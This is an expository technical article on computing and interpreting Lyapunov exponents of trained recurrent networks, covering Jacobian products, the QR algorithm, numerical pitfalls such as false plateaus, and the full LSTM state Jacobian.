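# Lyapunov exponents and Jacobian products in trained recurrent networks

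## Perturbations, Jacobian products and Lyapunov exponents

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The state is all the network keeps of its past, so a small change to it can affect everything that follows. The change might come from a different word early in a text, from rounding error, or from a vector that an experimenter adds. Over later steps it may grow, stay the same size or die away. Lyapunov exponents, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, are the long-run average rates of that growth or decay. Mathematicians developed them to study dynamical systems, especially chaotic ones, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially. They also apply to recurrent networks whose update has a derivative.

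In its general form the update is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $x_t$ is the input at that step. The state includes everything that passes from one step to the next. In an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common design with gates that control what the network stores and forgets) it therefore comprises two vectors, the hidden vector and the cell vector. Training fixes $F$, and the trained network applies the same $F$ at every step. The input sequence and the starting state $h_0$ remain free. Stability is for this reason a property of a network together with its inputs: the same weights may damp a perturbation on one kind of text and amplify it on another.

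### The step Jacobian and the Jacobian product

The simplest standard case is the tanh network, which Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, take as their starting point:

$$h_t = \tanh(a_t), \qquad a_t = V h_{t-1} + U x_t + b.$$

Here $V$ holds the recurrent weights, $U$ the input weights and $b$ a constant, and tanh squashes each component into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that component $j$ of the old state shifts by a tiny amount $\delta$. Component $i$ of $a_t$ then shifts by $V_{ij}\delta$, and tanh passes this on after multiplying it by its own slope at that point, which is $1 - \tanh^2(a_{t,i})$, or $1 - h_{t,i}^2$. Collecting these numbers for all $i$ and $j$ gives the step Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one:

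$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, V.$$

The input enters this formula only through the slopes. A unit with a value near 0 has a slope near 1 and transmits perturbations almost in full. At a value of 0.9 the slope is 0.19, and at 0.99 it is about 0.02, so an input that drives many units towards their limits makes the network less sensitive to perturbations at that step.

Now let two copies of the network read the same inputs, one from $h_0$ and the other from $h_0 + \epsilon u_0$, with $\epsilon$ very small. To first order the difference between them obeys $u_t = J_t u_{t-1}$, and repeating this from the start gives

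$$u_t = J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_1\, u_0 = T_t\, u_0.$$

The matrix $T_t$ is the Jacobian product. Its factors generally do not commute, so their order matters, and each is evaluated at the state the network occupied at that step. The derivation assumes that the inputs are fixed. In free-running generation, where the model's outputs become its next inputs, a perturbation can also change later inputs, and $J_t$ alone does not include that effect.

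With a single unit, the Jacobian product is a product of ordinary numbers. If the recurrent weight is 1.2 and the inputs make the unit alternate between 0 and 0.577, the corresponding slopes of the activation function are 1 and 0.667, so a perturbation is multiplied alternately by 1.2 and 0.8. These factors average exactly 1, but the perturbation shrinks because every two steps multiply it by 0.96. Since the factors multiply, its exponential growth rate is the average of their logarithms, about −0.020 per step.

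### Singular values and the Lyapunov spectrum

A real network has hundreds or thousands of state dimensions, and the Jacobian product may stretch some directions while it shrinks others. Perturbations up to some tiny length form a ball around $h_0$. A matrix deforms this ball into an ellipsoid whose half-axes, as multiples of the ball's radius, are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_N$. Quas (2016), in *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems*, derives this algebraically by writing every square matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The largest singular value is the greatest stretch in any direction, and $\sigma_2$ is the greatest stretch among directions perpendicular to that one. If a two-dimensional state has singular values 3 and 0.01, a small disc of perturbations becomes a sliver 300 times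 as long as it is wide.

Eigenvalues are less useful here because they describe directions that a matrix maps onto themselves, and when the matrix changes at each step, a direction may never return to itself. Eigenvalues can also miss temporary growth.

As the run gets longer, the axes of the ellipsoid typically grow or shrink exponentially, and the Lyapunov exponents are the rates:

$$\lambda_i = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \sigma_i(T_t), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

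The Lyapunov spectrum consists of all $N$ exponents in descending order. This formula divides by the number of steps, but Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, divides by elapsed physical time because his update approximates a continuous-time system. Published values can therefore have different units, which need to be checked before comparing them.

*What are Lyapunov exponents, and why are they interesting?* (Wilkinson, 2016) uses an equivalent definition that follows a single vector: $\lambda$ is an exponent if the length of some non-zero perturbation $u_0$ grows in the long run like $e^{\lambda t}$. Almost any $u_0$ yields $\lambda_1$, because it has at least a small component along the fastest-growing direction and that component eventually dominates. The smaller exponents govern perturbations in subspaces that Quas describes as nested: the vectors that grow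 at rate $\lambda_2$ or slower form a subspace, within it lie those that grow at $\lambda_3$ or slower, and so on. Rounding soon gives a vector in one of these subspaces a component outside it, so a computer cannot find the smaller exponents by following that vector alone. Practical calculations instead re-orthogonalise a set of vectors repeatedly (the QR algorithm).

The definition contains two limits, and Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, stress that the perturbation must become infinitesimal before the time becomes infinite. In a chaotic network whose state is bounded, two copies that start a finite distance apart can separate only as far as the bounds allow, so the average growth rate of the distance between them would go to zero as time goes to infinity.

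### From exponents to steps

A Lyapunov exponent of $\lambda$ multiplies a perturbation by $e^{\lambda}$ per step on average. The perturbation therefore halves (if $\lambda < 0$) or doubles (if $\lambda > 0$) in $\ln 2/|\lambda|$ steps. At $\lambda = -0.01$ it halves in about 69 steps, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it doubles in about 14.

| Exponent per step | Factor per step | Half-life or doubling time | Size after 100 steps, from 1 |
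|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.905 | halves in 6.9 steps | 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | 0.990 | halves in 69 steps | 0.37 |
| −0.001 | 0.999 | halves in 693 steps | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | neither | 1 |
| +0.05 | 1.051 | doubles in 13.9 steps | 148 |

Small differences between exponents near zero thus separate a network that has lost a perturbation within a sentence from one that still carries it pages later. The conversion uses an average rate, so it can be wrong for a particular perturbation. Quas checks it on the logistic map $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$, a one-dimensional textbook case of chaos with exponent $\ln 2$, so errors double at each step on average. Two starting points $10^{-30}$ apart should then be about $1.1 \times 10^{-15}$ apart after 50 steps, but the actual distance is $3.4 \times 10^{-16}$. The prediction is impressively close for an extrapolation across fifteen orders of magnitude, but it still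 overstates the size of this perturbation by a factor of a little over three.

### When the limit exists

The definition does not guarantee that the averages converge. If a network's inputs damp perturbations for 10 steps, amplify them for the next 100, damp them for 1,000 and so on, the average growth rate will swing back and forth forever. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, published in full in *A multiplicative ergodic theorem* (Oseledets, 1968), rules out such cases for almost every run.

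The theorem requires a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, and integrable Jacobians, meaning roughly that the logarithm of the largest stretch per step has a finite average. Under these conditions the limits exist for almost every run. There are at most $N$ distinct exponents, and their multiplicities (the number of dimensions that share each value) add up to $N$. If the process is also ergodic, almost every run has the same exponents. Wilkinson defines a process as ergodic if any set of possibilities that the dynamics map onto itself has probability 0 or 1, so the process does not split into separate parts that a run can never leave. A source that tosses a coin once and then emits only French or only Python code forever is stationary but not ergodic. A network reading from it may have one spectrum for French and another for Python, and the average of the two spectra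 would not describe the network's behavior on either kind of input.

A tanh network always satisfies the upper bound in the integrability condition, because no slope exceeds 1 and so no step can stretch a perturbation by more than the largest singular value of $V$. A step may, however, shrink some direction to zero, for instance when $V$ does not have full rank. Quas states a version of the theorem for this case, in which exponents may equal minus infinity. Perturbations in the corresponding directions vanish faster than any exponential.

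The exponents exist by a short argument that Quas credits to Raghunathan. The largest stretch over $n + m$ steps cannot exceed the largest stretch over the first $n$ steps times the largest over the next $m$. Its logarithm is therefore subadditive, and Kingman's theorem of 1968 shows that the per-step average of a subadditive quantity converges in a stationary, ergodic process. The same argument applies to $k$-dimensional volumes, whose largest growth factor is $\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k$. If $L_k$ is the resulting long-run growth rate, then $\lambda_k = L_k - L_{k-1}$. The harder part of the proof concerns the directions associated with each rate. Neither part gives a speed of convergence, so the theorem cannot be used to tell whether 100 steps are enough or 100,000 are needed.

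### Networks driven by inputs

Oseledets' theorem applies most directly to a system that applies the same map at every step. A network that reads text applies, in effect, a different map at each step, because $x_t$ differs. The theory of random dynamical systems handles this by treating the current state and the whole sequence of future inputs as a single point. Each step updates the state with the first input in the sequence and then deletes that input. This enlarged map is the same at every step, and the Jacobian product is again a product of matrices along one of its trajectories. *Normal Forms for Rough Differential Equations* (2026) gives the general definition, in which one system models how the random input evolves and drives a second system.

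Theorems on Lyapunov exponents differ in how random they require the inputs to be. *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents* (Young, 2013) reviews the case in which the map at each step is drawn independently, where the exponents are constants that do not depend on the draw. Successive words in a text are not independent, but a more general theorem in *Random Dynamical Systems* covers any stationary sequence of random matrices. The exponents then exist, and if the sequence is also ergodic they are again constants, although their directions still vary from one sequence to the next. Under these conditions, two texts from the same source should yield the same spectrum in the long run. Changing the source, say from prose to code, may change the spectrum.

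In a driven network, the sign of $\lambda_1$ indicates whether runs from different starting states converge under the same input. Vogt and colleagues simulated tanh networks from ten starting states under each of two random input sequences. When $\lambda_1$ was negative, the activity eventually depended on the input sequence and no longer on the starting state. The time-varying trajectory to which the runs converge is called a random sink. When $\lambda_1$ was positive, runs with the same input stayed apart. Young's review notes that for independent random maps with $\lambda_1 < 0$, almost all solutions converge to a finite number of trajectories, but not necessarily to a single one. Convergence to a single trajectory requires further conditions, and Engelken and colleagues point out that even when these hold, the theorems don't specify how long convergence takes. If it takes very long, it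 may have no practical importance.

A finite text fits badly with most of these assumptions. It ends, so the infinite-time limit can't be taken. Its statistics drift, as when an article passes from narrative to a table to a list of references. The state usually starts at zero, which may be far from the states the network reaches later. The finite-time exponent, $\frac{1}{T}\ln\sigma_i(T_T)$ over the $T$ steps of the text, needs no theorem, since the matrix product and its singular values exist for any finite text. This number describes one network on one text. To define exponents for the network itself, a researcher has to assume that the text is a sample from a stationary source, for instance passages from random positions in a very large and homogeneous corpus, and treat the finite-time value as an estimate.

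Vogt and colleagues take this second approach. They expect the theory to extend to inputs with finite low-order moments and finite correlation times, in which they include character streams, but they don't prove it. This seems reasonable for short-range patterns such as spelling, but it is less obviously right for a novel, where a name from the first chapter can return in the last.

### What the spectrum measures

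Most uses of the spectrum reduce it to one of four numbers. A hypothetical network with a five-dimensional state and exponents of 0.05, 0.01, −0.02, −0.10 and −0.50 per step shows how different these numbers are.

The largest exponent, 0.05, is the rate at which nearby states separate, so a generic small perturbation doubles in about 14 steps. Because the exponent is positive, the network is chaotic provided that its state stays bounded. Young warns that the exponent describes the separation only while the original and perturbed runs remain very close together.

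All five exponents sum to −0.56, the growth rate of volume. A small five-dimensional blob of states loses almost half its volume per step, even as it lengthens in two directions, so chaos and overall compression coexist without difficulty. The sum equals the long-run average of $\ln|\det J_t|$, because determinants multiply and the absolute determinant of a matrix is the product of its singular values. For the tanh network this gives

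$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \ln|\det V| + \Big\langle \sum_i \ln(1 - h_{t,i}^2) \Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over time. The last term can never be positive. A tanh network with orthogonal recurrent weights, for which $|\det V| = 1$, must therefore compress volume whenever its units are active. Vogt and colleagues use the sum divided by $N$, the mean exponent, as a measure of this contraction.

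Between lines that lengthen and five-dimensional volumes that shrink there is a dimension at which the two effects balance. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension locates it. Add the exponents from the top until one more would make the total negative, let $j$ be the number added so far, and interpolate:

$$D_{KY} = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

In the example the running totals are 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 and −0.06, so $j = 3$ and the Kaplan–Yorke dimension is $3 + 0.04/0.10 = 3.4$. This estimates the dimension of the attractor, the set of states on which the network settles, which in chaotic systems is often a fractal. Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that it equals the information dimension, a measure of how the visited states fill space at finer and finer resolution. Mathematicians have proved this only in special cases. Engelken and colleagues cite a proof that the Kaplan–Yorke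 dimension is at least as large as the box-counting dimension, which is found by counting the small boxes needed to cover the attractor. They use the Lyapunov spectrum because the data needed for direct counting grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules it out for large networks.

The positive exponents sum to 0.06, an estimate of the entropy rate. This quantity, introduced by Kolmogorov and Sinai, measures how fast an observer with limited resolution gains information about where a run began. The observer sees only which cell of space the state lies in, so two starting states in the same cell look identical until chaos moves them into different cells. From then on, the sequence of cell labels distinguishes them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.06 nats per step is about one bit every 12 steps.

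Ruelle proved that the entropy rate never exceeds the sum of the positive exponents. It can be smaller, as in Young's simple example of "wasted expansion", where a map stretches a region so far that parts of it spill over the edge of the box. Those parts add to the exponent but not to the entropy. Equality, known as Pesin's formula, holds when the long-run distribution of states is smooth along the expanding directions. For driven systems, there is a proof of equality for independent random maps that have a positive largest exponent and a stationary distribution with a density. This proof does not cover systems driven by correlated text. The entropy in driven systems is also defined for a given input sequence, so it excludes the unpredictability of the text itself.

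If every exponent is negative, the Kaplan–Yorke dimension and the sum of positive exponents are both zero. For a given input, nearby states then converge to the same trajectory. Many useful networks behave this way. Their spectrum is still informative because it shows how many directions have perturbations that decay slowly and how many have perturbations that vanish at once.

### Why the choice of coordinates does not matter

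A network's state has no privileged description. One could rescale its units, rotate the axes or apply any smooth, invertible transformation $g$, and the network would compute the same outputs from the new variables. The singular values of a single step Jacobian generally change under such a transformation. In the new coordinates the Jacobian product is

$$T_t' = Dg(h_t)\; T_t\; Dg(h_0)^{-1},$$

where $Dg$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. All the conversions between steps cancel in pairs, and only one at each end remains. If $g$ stretches or shrinks lengths by at most a factor of 10, the two ends together change the logarithm of any singular value by at most $2\ln 10$, or 4.6, however long the run is. Over 1,000 steps that is less than 0.005 per step, and in the limit it disappears. Over 20 steps it can reach 0.23 per step, enough to turn apparent growth into decay. Finite-time exponents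 over short runs therefore do depend on coordinates. The same argument shows why the limit is independent of the way one measures length, a point which Wilkinson leaves to her readers as an exercise.

Some authors define the state of a tanh network as the vector $h_t$, after the tanh is applied, and others as $a_t$, before it. The step Jacobians are then $D_t V$ and $V D_{t-1}$ respectively, where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes at step $t$. These matrices have different singular values, but over a long run their products alternate the same factors of $V$ and slopes and differ only at the ends. Both choices therefore give the same Lyapunov spectrum as long as the slopes stay away from zero.

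Attractor dimension and entropy rate are also invariant in this way when they are computed from the exponents. Clark contrasts them with the participation ratio, a popular measure of dimension based on principal component analysis (which finds the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most). The participation ratio depends on the choice of variables, so it can differ between $a_t$ and $h_t$ in the same run.

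## Computing the spectrum of a trained network

The standard method for computing the exponents uses the step Jacobians from running the network on a text, but never multiplies out the whole chain. Multiplying them all together, finding the singular values of the product and dividing their logarithms by the number of steps follows directly from the definition, but on a computer it can give wrong answers after a few dozen steps.

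### Why direct multiplication fails

Single precision, a common format on graphics processors, can store numbers up to about $10^{38}$, and double precision up to about $10^{308}$. In *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025) multiplied long chains of random matrices with standard normal entries, in sizes from 8 × 8 to 1024 × 1024. Every chain failed early in both formats. A 1024 × 1024 matrix of this kind makes a typical vector about 32 times as long, so the product exceeds the single-precision limit after roughly 25 multiplications. In a stable network, the entries of the Jacobian product shrink instead, until they round to zero.

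Dividing the running product by its own size every few steps keeps the entries in range, but the product also loses precision, and usually much sooner. A two-dimensional example with the same Jacobian at every step makes this visible:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618, so its exponents are 0.481 and −0.481. The powers of $J$ contain Fibonacci numbers, and after 40 steps the product is

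$$J^{40} = \begin{pmatrix} 165580141 & 102334155 \\ 102334155 & 63245986 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Double precision holds each of these entries exactly. The determinant, which equals 1, is the difference between two products of about $1.05 \times 10^{16}$. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart, so the subtraction gives 0 or 2. The larger singular value is now $2.3 \times 10^8$ and the smaller is $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$. Rounding errors scale with the larger value and exceed the smaller one, so the information about the decaying direction is lost, even though no entry is near the limits of the format.

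The general reason, according to Engelken and colleagues, is that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the Jacobian product grows exponentially with time. Double precision carries about 16 significant digits, so the slowest-growing direction is lost to rounding error after about $37/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_N)$ steps. For a network with a top exponent of 0.05 and a bottom exponent of −0.50, this happens after about 67 steps.

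### The QR algorithm

Vogt and colleagues credit the usual remedy to a 1980 paper by Benettin, Galgani, Giorgilli and Strelcyn. The method carries a set of perpendicular unit vectors along the run and makes them perpendicular again before they all collapse onto the fastest-growing direction. To find the first $m$ exponents:

1. Choose a starting state and an $N \times m$ matrix $Q_0$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.
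2. At each step, evaluate the step Jacobian $J_t$ and update the state.
3. Multiply the vectors by the Jacobian, which gives $J_t Q_{t-1}$.
4. Factor the result as $Q_t R_t$, where the columns of $Q_t$ are again perpendicular unit vectors and $R_t$ is upper triangular, with zeros below its diagonal.
5. Add the logarithms of the $m$ diagonal entries of $R_t$ to $m$ running totals.
6. After $T$ steps, divide each total by $T$.

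The fourth step is the QR factorisation. One way to do this is to take the columns in order, subtract from each its components along the earlier ones, and scale what is left to length 1. The diagonal entries of $R_t$ are the lengths before scaling. The product of the first $k$ entries is therefore the factor by which a $k$-dimensional volume has changed (a length for $k=1$, an area for $k=2$). The long-run growth rate of $k$-dimensional volumes is $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$, so the $k$-th running average converges to $\lambda_k$. Some software returns negative diagonal entries, in which case their absolute values go into the logarithms.

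The repeated straightening discards nothing. Chaining the factorisations together gives

$$J_T \cdots J_1 Q_0 = Q_T\, R_T R_{T-1} \cdots R_1,$$

and the diagonal of a product of triangular matrices is the product of their diagonals. The algorithm thus keeps the whole Jacobian product in factored form, and adds logarithms where direct multiplication would overflow.

The calculation for the Fibonacci matrix is short enough to do by hand. The first step multiplies the matrix by the identity, which gives the columns (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first column has length 1.414, whose logarithm is 0.347, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.707, 0.707). The second column has a component of 0.707 along this vector. Subtracting that component leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.707 and logarithm −0.347. The next step multiplies the matrix by the two vectors, both scaled to length 1.

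| Step | First column before scaling | Its length, $R_{11}$ | $\ln R_{11}$ | $\ln R_{22}$ | Running average of $\ln R_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 1)$ | 1.414 | 0.347 | −0.347 | 0.347 |
| 2 | $(2, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.581 | 0.458 | −0.458 | 0.402 |
| 3 | $(3, 2)/\sqrt{5}$ | 1.612 | 0.478 | −0.478 | 0.427 |
| 4 | $(5, 3)/\sqrt{13}$ | 1.617 | 0.481 | −0.481 | 0.441 |

The average over all four steps is 0.441, 8% below the true exponent of 0.481, while the average over the last two is 0.479. The early values are low because the starting vector (1, 0) takes a few steps to turn towards the direction of fastest growth, (1.618, 1). Over a long run the shortfalls add up to 0.162, so an average over all $T$ steps is too low by $0.162/T$, or 0.0016 after 100 steps. The largest singular value of the product gives 0.481 at every length in this example, so QR averages and finite-time exponents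 are different quantities over a finite run.

### Warm-up, run length and averaging

To remove this bias, most implementations discard a warm-up period, which gives the state time to reach the region it occupies in normal operation and the columns of $Q$ time to turn into their long-run directions. Vogt and colleagues compared calculations with no warm-up and with warm-ups of 100 and 250 steps, and the estimates without a warm-up changed much more at the beginning. They suggest skipping the QR step during the warm-up to save time. This doesn't affect the state, which does not depend on $Q$, but over a long warm-up the columns of $Q$ would collapse as they do in direct multiplication, so they still need an occasional QR step.

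Two neighbouring columns align faster when the gap between their exponents is larger. Each step multiplies their misalignment by about $e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_{i+1})}$, which is 0.38 for the Fibonacci matrix. In a network with hundreds of exponents, neighbours may differ by only 0.01, and the same reduction takes nearly 100 steps. This slow alignment causes little error, because mixing two directions that grow at nearly the same rate hardly changes either average. A study of how a network handles the first sentence of a document needs to include the warm-up, because the network is then moving from the zero state to normal operation.

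Vogt and colleagues calculated spectra over 100 steps on each of 10 test-set input sequences and reported the mean of the 10 spectra. Their basic algorithm starts from a zero state and the identity matrix, without a warm-up. They observe that the running averages were changing very little by step 100. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because a running average changes more slowly as steps accumulate, even if it has not converged. The 101st step moves it by only about 1% of the difference between the new logarithm and the old average. Comparing the averages over the first and second halves of the run is a more demanding test.

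A run of 100 steps can separate an exponent of −0.5 from one of −0.1, but it cannot reliably separate −0.01 from zero. At this length, a change of coordinates that stretches or shrinks lengths by up to 10 times can shift an estimated exponent by up to 0.046 per step. Studying long memory means measuring exponents close to zero, which requires runs several times longer than the half-life of the memory being studied.

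Averaging over ten sequences of 100 steps reduces random error by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, but each sequence has the same kind of start-up bias, which averaging does not reduce. A single run of 1,000 steps would reduce both. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes ergodicity and short transients, and they leave the influence of the number of sequences to later work. The advantage of using ten sequences is that a graphics processor can handle them at once, whereas it must compute the steps of a single sequence in order.

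They plot the standard deviation across sequences as error bars, and their published code, *lyapunov hyperopt*, reports the same statistic. A standard deviation of 0.02 means that individual 100-step texts typically differ from the mean by about that much. The uncertainty of the mean of ten independent texts is smaller, about 0.006. Within one run, successive logarithms are correlated, so treating 1,000 steps as 1,000 independent measurements makes the error bar too narrow. Using averages over long blocks avoids most of this problem. Engelken and colleagues also consider variation between networks with different random weights, which shrinks in their simulations as networks grow. This variation remains for a trained network of fixed size, and measuring it requires training several copies from different starting weights.

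### The QR interval and the false plateau

The QR step is the slowest part of the calculation, and it is not necessary at every time step. If the program applies it only every $w$ steps, the vectors pass through $w$ Jacobians in a row, and direct multiplication does no harm as long as $w$ is small. Engelken and colleagues choose the interval from the largest ratio of singular values they are willing to tolerate, $\hat\kappa$:

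$$w \approx \frac{\ln \hat\kappa}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_m}.$$

If we allow a ratio of $10^8$ in double precision, a spectrum from 0.05 down to −0.50 requires a QR step about every 33 time steps. If the lowest exponent is −10, as can happen when a network erases some directions almost completely, the interval falls to one or two time steps. The formula requires exponents that are not known in advance, so the suggested approach is to do a short preliminary run with frequent QR steps, then use its results to choose the interval for a long run.

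Too long an interval produces a characteristic error. After $w$ steps the columns contain large components along the fastest-growing direction, and the factorisation has to subtract these to find what is left. The subtraction cannot be more accurate than the rounding error of the large components, which in double precision is about $10^{-16}$ of their size. Any remainder smaller than this consists of noise. The measured exponents therefore cannot fall much below

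$$\lambda_1 - \frac{37}{w},$$

and all the exponents that truly lie below this value bunch up near it. With $w = 100$ the floor is about 0.37 below the largest exponent. In single precision the 37 becomes about 17 and the floor rises to 0.17 below it. A plot of the spectrum then ends in a flat stretch that looks like a property of the network. Vogt and colleagues found this false plateau in the second half of a trained network's spectrum when they lengthened the interval, while the first half stayed nearly identical.

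They estimate that doing QR only every $w$ steps makes the calculation about $w$ times faster. This can hold only while QR dominates the running time, because every step still requires multiplying by $J_t$. Even with $w = 1$, double precision cannot resolve exponents below about $\lambda_1 - 37$, so a program will often report an exponent of minus infinity as a large negative number whose exact value is meaningless.

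### Checking the result

Engelken and colleagues describe eight controls for their simulations of random networks. These controls are for continuous-time models, whose equations the computer solves in small time steps, and some of them do not apply to a trained network that updates in discrete time steps.

| Control | Expected result | Use for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Exponents settle | Yes |
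| Shorter QR interval | Lowest exponents do not move | Yes |
| Different random $Q_0$ | Same spectrum | Yes |
| Higher numerical precision | Same spectrum | Yes, as a spot check |
| Larger network | Shape of the spectrum settles | Only by training networks of several sizes |
| Smaller time step | Spectrum settles | Only for continuous-time models |
| Exponent along the direction of motion | Tends to zero with the time step | Only for continuous-time models without varying input |
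| Comparison with mean-field theory, which predicts $\lambda_1$ for very large random networks | Agreement | Only before training, for random weights |

In their tests with networks of 1,000 units and a time step of one hundredth of the units' time constant, a QR step every 100 time steps was frequent enough. The resulting errors in entropy rate and attractor dimension were orders of magnitude smaller than the differences between random networks.

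The determinant provides a further check that takes little computation. When a program follows all $N$ vectors, the logarithms of the diagonal entries of $R_t$ must add up to $\ln|\det J_t|$, and a false plateau makes their sum too high. *Theory and computation of covariant Lyapunov vectors* (2011) gives a suitable test case, a three-dimensional generalisation of the Hénon map with exponents of 0.225, 0.188 and −2.716. Each step of this map multiplies volumes by 0.1, and the exponents sum to −2.303, the logarithm of 0.1. This check can detect errors in the sum of the exponents but not in how that sum is divided among them. Known cases such as the Fibonacci matrix are more useful for finding errors of the second kind.

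The same work warns against reading fine detail into a computed spectrum. When two or more exponents are exactly equal, numerical error usually makes their computed values differ slightly, especially in high-dimensional systems. A group of directions with the same growth rate may therefore appear as a smooth slope in the plot.

### What counts as the state

None of these checks detects a Jacobian that leaves out part of the state. The state consists of the numbers one would have to save to stop the network and resume it later with identical results. For a tanh network, this is the hidden vector. For an LSTM with $N$ units, it is the hidden vector $h$ and the cell vector $c$, so there are $2N$ exponents. The LSTM's gates are not part of the state, because the network computes them afresh at each step from $h_{t-1}$ and the input. Other models have gates that are part of the state. In *Theory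 of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021) study a network with two kinds of gate that change gradually, with their own time constants, so its Jacobian is $3N \times 3N$.

The LSTM update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors component by component. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell vector survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell vector shows in $h_t$. Each gate is a sigmoid function, with values between 0 and 1, of $U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b$, with its own weights $U_f$, $U_i$ or $U_o$; the candidate is a tanh of the same kind of expression, with weights $U_g$.

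To obtain the step Jacobian, first change $h_{t-1}$ and hold $c_{t-1}$ fixed. The cell vector responds through both gates and the candidate:

$$C_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big) U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big) U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-g_t^2)\big) U_g.$$

The hidden vector responds to the same change in two ways, directly through the output gate and indirectly through $c_t$. With

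$$O_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t)\big) U_o, \qquad S_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big),$$

its response is $O_t + S_t C_t$. Now change $c_{t-1}$ and hold $h_{t-1}$ fixed. The gates stay as they are, so the cell vector responds by $F_t = \mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ and the hidden vector by $S_t F_t$. Together these four blocks form the full Jacobian:

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} O_t + S_t C_t & S_t F_t \\ C_t & F_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

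Subtracting $S_t$ times the lower row from the upper one leaves $O_t$ and 0 in the upper row, so $\det J_t = \det O_t \det F_t$. The determinant check therefore works for LSTMs too.

The preprint by Vogt and colleagues gives only the upper left block. Its formula for the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ treats $c_{t-1}$ as a constant and omits $F_t$ and $S_t F_t$, the terms that carry a change from one cell vector to the next. Multiplying these blocks over many steps therefore does not give the hidden-state block of the true Jacobian product. Over two steps, a change in $h_{t-1}$ can reach $h_{t+1}$ through $h_t$ or through $c_t$, and the product includes only the route through $h_t$.

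The error can be large. In an LSTM whose recurrent weights are all zero, the upper left block is zero and the formula implies that every perturbation vanishes at once. If the forget gates stay at 0.99, however, a change to the cell vector decays with an exponent of −0.01 and a half-life of 69 steps, and the hidden vector reflects it throughout. Even the sign can be wrong. Take a single unit with constant values $f = 0.99$, $S = 0.5$, $C = 0.1$ and $O = 0.05$. The hidden vector alone gives a factor of 0.1 per step, hence an exponent of −2.30. The full matrix

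$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.495 \\ 0.1 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1.043 and 0.047, so its largest exponent is +0.04 and perturbations grow.

In the 2022 journal version, Vogt and colleagues still count one exponent per LSTM unit. As in the preprint, they caution that the degrees of freedom need to be chosen with care, and they mention that gating variables could add another $N$ exponents. In a standard LSTM, the additional exponents come from the cell vector, not the gating variables. If Vogt and colleagues used the preprint's formula, the published exponents may still correlate with network performance, but they are not the decay rates of the network's state. Engelken and colleagues count all $2N$ dimensions when they report the attractor dimension of random LSTMs.

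Including unnecessary variables in the state distorts the spectrum far less than omitting a necessary one. For example, an LSTM's next step doesn't depend on the old values of its gates, so including them in the state adds an exponent of minus infinity for each gate variable and leaves the rest of the spectrum unchanged.

Vogt and colleagues note that when each layer of a stacked network feeds only the layer above it, the Jacobian of the whole stack is block triangular. In the long-run limit, the exponents of such a system are those of its diagonal blocks, so a program can compute each layer's exponents separately, using the output of the layer below as input. Perturbations that pass between layers can still grow temporarily, which these separate spectra do not show.

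### Cost and large models

Vogt and colleagues timed their procedure on two single-layer LSTMs, using hand-derived formulas for the Jacobian. The first, with 512 units, predicted the next character of *War and Peace*. It reached its lowest validation loss after about 26 passes through the training text, and computing one spectrum took the same time as 1.04 passes. The second, with 256 units, predicted motion-capture data. It needed about 2,400 training iterations, and computing one spectrum took the same time as 104 iterations. In both cases, a spectrum took about 4% of the training time. Vogt and colleagues describe this as almost two orders of magnitude faster than training, but it is only about 25 times faster.

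The percentage also depends on how often one computes the spectrum. They propose the spectrum as an early indicator of performance, and computing it once after a few passes would take little time, but computing it after every pass would double the training time. Computing one spectrum over 1,000 characters takes as long as training on about 2.6 million characters, because every step involves operations on matrices with 512 rows and columns. Including the cell vector doubles the dimension. Since the number of operations grows with the cube of the dimension, this could multiply the time for one spectrum by up to eight, to around 30% of training time.

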